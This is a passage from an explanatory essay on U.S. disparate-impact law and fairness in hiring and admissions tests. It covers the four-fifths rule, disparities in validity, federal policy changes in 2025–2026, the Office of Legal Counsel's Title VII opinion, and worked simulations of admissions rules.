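An employer also cannot discard a test merely because the results are unequal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

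Federal agencies introduced a rough guide to unequal selection rates in 1978, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a disparity as evidence of adverse impact if

selection rate of the disadvantaged group / selection rate of the advantaged group < 0.8.

If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold. The agencies meant the threshold as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim stress that it has never been a legal definition of discrimination, and that courts have found disparate impact when the ratio was above the threshold and declined to find it when the ratio was below.

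| Applicants | Selection rates | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men and 100 women | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 10 men and 10 women | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes |
| White and Black, selective employer | 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Yes |
| White and Black, less selective employer | 90% and 73% | 0.81 | No |

With only ten applicants of each sex, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the disparity. Even with 100 of each, a difference of at least ten percentage points would arise by chance about 10% of the time if men and women were equally likely to be selected. Courts therefore usually ask whether a difference is statistically significant, although even a trivial difference will be significant in a large enough sample.

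The last two rows show how much the ratio depends on selectivity. The selective employer fails with a difference of half a percentage point in selection rates, while the less selective one passes with a difference of 17 points, although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the rule as a target. A developer may test a hiring model, remove the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, and repeat until the model passes. But a model that selects people at random would also pass. A developer can also get a model to pass by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, which changes nothing for real applicants.

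An employer can also satisfy a test based on the ratio of pass rates by lowering the cut-off. Suppose scores in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 and −0.7. A cut-off of 0 passes 50% of the higher-scoring group and 24% of the other, a ratio of 0.48. A cut-off of −2 passes 98% and 90%, a ratio of 0.92. The screening step then satisfies the test, but the lower-scoring group is still at a disadvantage if the employer interviews the remaining candidates in order of score.

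Unlike most other measures, comparisons of selection rates do not use records of later performance, so biased performance reviews cannot hide a disparity. Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep these comparisons and add others.

### Disparities in validity

A test can select two groups at equal rates but work for only one of them. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are qualified. In group A, the test passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. In group B, it passes 50% of both qualified and unqualified applicants. Both groups have a pass rate of 50%, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1, but the test does not distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants in group B.

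Raghavan and Kim want audits to report three further measures: a model's overall accuracy, its accuracy within each group, and whether the same prediction corresponds to the same average outcome in every group. They recommend reporting these before an employer uses the model, because afterwards nobody will learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims, because the results depend on the quality of the developer's data.

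A 2026 proposal for fair lending would make accuracy part of disparate-impact law. It distinguishes disparities in outcomes, such as loan approval rates, from disparities in validity, which are differences between groups in how closely decisions follow an underlying characteristic such as creditworthiness. Reducing one kind of disparity can increase the other.

In the earlier pass-fail example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and 56% of group A and 38% of group B pass the test. The correlation between passing and being qualified is 0.59 in group A and 0.57 in group B. If the institution equalised the pass rates by passing a random 18 of every 62 people it had rejected in group B, it would remove the disparity in outcomes but create one in validity, because the correlation in group B would fall to 0.39.

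A random draw is a crude way to equalise rates, and a better test for group B might reduce both disparities. The proposal therefore relies on the search for less discriminatory alternatives, which is already part of disparate-impact analysis. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different group gaps, so better alternatives may exist even when the developer didn't find them. But measuring validity, like applying Cleary's rule, requires an unbiased record of how people later performed.

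### The federal position in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, although the doctrine remains part of employment law. The Department of Education (2026) traces the change to an executive order of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025.

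The Department of Education did the same in July 2026. Its civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination, according to Mitropoulos and Hildonen's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026). The department argued that the old rule had pushed schools into racial balancing, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Sixty civil rights and education organisations objected that discrimination is not always explicit. The change matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

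Employment law is different because disparate impact is written into Title VII. The main challenge to it is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch.

1. The Constitution forbids the government to make employers discriminate by race, or to pressure them to do so.
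2. Nearly every selection method affects some groups more than others, so liability for unequal effects alone pressures employers to balance their numbers by race.
3. Courts should therefore read Title VII to cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

On this reading, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose to use them. The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well.

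*Griggs* is an obvious problem for this argument. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination by Duke Power, yet the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts are a reason to doubt the lower courts' finding, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on such doubts.

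The requirement to prove causation also raises the question of what to compare the scoring rule with, which statistics alone cannot settle. Suppose an employer hires by the machine's score in the worked example. The scoring rule causes the whole gap in hiring compared with a lottery, but adds only 0.1 points to the gap in scores compared with an engine that measures proficiency without bias. The Office of Legal Counsel would exclude disparities that come from "external factors". If those include unequal schooling, a worker could challenge only the 0.1 points. That reading would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the diploma rule excluded Black workers largely because of unequal schooling.

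*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, notes that the opinion does not change Title VII. Workers can still sue, and Supreme Court precedent still binds the courts.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House for review its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree, which cautions that such dates often slip. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official method for proving that a test is job-related, but employers who cannot prove it would still be liable. Ogletree also advises employers to keep their validation records,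 because some states and cities are expanding their own rules, including mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### The dispute over college admissions tests

Admissions tests raise the question of where a score gap arose. In 2019 critics asked the University of California to stop using them, partly because average scores differed by race and family income. The National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional association of testing specialists, replied in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) that such differences do not show test bias. It attributed them to unequal schools, teachers and communities, and compared criticising the test to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". It also quoted the profession's *Standards*, which treat group differences as a reason for closer scrutiny but not as evidence of bias in themselves.

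The council is right that a gap in average scores is not enough to show bias, but unequal schooling does not rule it out. In the worked example, the machine's deduction and a much larger gap in proficiency are both present. The council accuses the critics of confusing correlation with causation, but its own statement that unequal opportunities cause the disparities in performance is also a causal claim. Supporting it takes evidence beyond average scores, such as studies of DIF and of what happens when schooling improves.

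Someone can accept everything the council says about the test and still object to colleges using scores to decide who gets more education. If students score low because they had worse schools, ranking applicants by score gives the least further education to those who have already received the least. Those students lose opportunities because of a disadvantage that somebody else caused, even if the test measures its effects accurately.

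Defenders of the tests can answer that a college needs students who can do the work, and that removing a test does not remove the disadvantage. Other parts of an application, such as essays and activities, may also depend on family money. A study of bias in the test cannot settle whether places should go to the best-prepared applicants, those who would gain most, or those who achieved most with what they had, so both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about admissions.

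### Equal admission rates with an accurate test

A college can use a perfectly accurate test of proficiency and still choose to equalise admission rates, because the college decides how to use the scores. Extending the worked example shows the trade-offs between different choices. Suppose 1,000 people, 500 from each group, apply for 200 places, and the test now reports proficiency exactly. Proficiency averages 0 in the advantaged group and −0.7 in the disadvantaged group. Within each group, both proficiency and resources follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

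| Admissions rule | Advantaged students admitted | Disadvantaged students admitted | Ratio of admission rates | Average proficiency of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 147 | 53 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| Highest on a noisier record instead of the test | 134 | 66 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Scores plus 0.5 points per missing unit of resources | 116 | 84 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Scores plus 0.7 points per missing unit of resources | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
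| Top fifth of each group | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Lottery | 100 | 100 | 1 | −0.35 |

Admitting the top fifth of each group lowers the average proficiency of admitted students by only 0.08 compared with strict ranking, which admits the highest scorers regardless of group. The change mainly hurts 47 advantaged applicants, who lose places that would go to them instead of 47 disadvantaged applicants under strict ranking. Equal admission rates also mean the college has to teach students with a wider range of preparation, because admitted students average 1.40 in one group and 0.70 in the other, compared with 1.17 and 1.02 under strict ranking.

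If the groups are races, taking the top fifth of each is disparate treatment, so a college would have to use something like resources instead. The 0.7-point adjustment also produces equal rates but lowers average proficiency by 0.46. In this example, an extra unit of resources raises proficiency by only half a point, so the adjustment more than cancels the advantage. Within both groups, the college would pass over some proficient students from richer families for less proficient students from poorer ones. The 0.5-point adjustment lowers average proficiency by a smaller amount. It more than doubles the ratio but leaves it below four-fifths.

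Such an adjustment may also face a legal challenge. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that a race-neutral policy is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school district's admissions policy based on a similar argument. A college that wanted to help poorer applicants of every race would be in a stronger legal position.

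Admitting the highest scorers overall instead of the top fifth of each group cuts the number of disadvantaged students admitted from 100 to 53. Simulations in the Harvard case produced a drop of similar size. In its 2020 ruling, the federal appeals court cited an estimate that the African American share of Harvard's students would fall from 14% to 6%, and the Hispanic share from 14% to 9%, if Harvard stopped considering race and changed nothing else. Such simulations hold the applicants and the other admissions criteria fixed, so they can miss the effects of new recruitment or changes in who applies.

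A college could instead drop the test and use the noisier record in the table, which measures proficiency without bias, but half of whose variance within each group is noise. This admits 13 more disadvantaged students and lowers average proficiency by 0.40, because the noise makes admission depend more on luck. The college would admit more disadvantaged students and keep average proficiency higher if it kept the test and added half a point per missing unit of resources. This result depends on the test being accurate. If the test were biased and the other record were not, dropping the test could lower average proficiency by less.

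Under a test-optional policy, applicants decide whether to submit their scores, and some may decide badly. Suppose a disadvantaged applicant in the example has a score of 0.8 and one unit less of resources than the advantaged group's average. The applicant might withhold the score after seeing that admitted students average 0.91. But a college that adds half a point for this disadvantage would count the score as 1.3, well above the cut-off of about 0.63. Dartmouth College restored its test requirement in 2024 after its own researchers found that some less advantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. This evidence comes from one highly selective college that considers applicants' backgrounds when reading their scores. Such applicants would have less reason to submit scores to a college that ignores background.

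All the rules in the table take applicants' proficiency as given. If an earlier intervention had equalised resources, the gap in proficiency would be −0.2 instead of −0.7. Ranking by score alone would then admit 86 disadvantaged students, and the average proficiency of those admitted would rise to 1.31. No rule in the table matches both figures. However, a college cannot make this change in time for this year's applicants.
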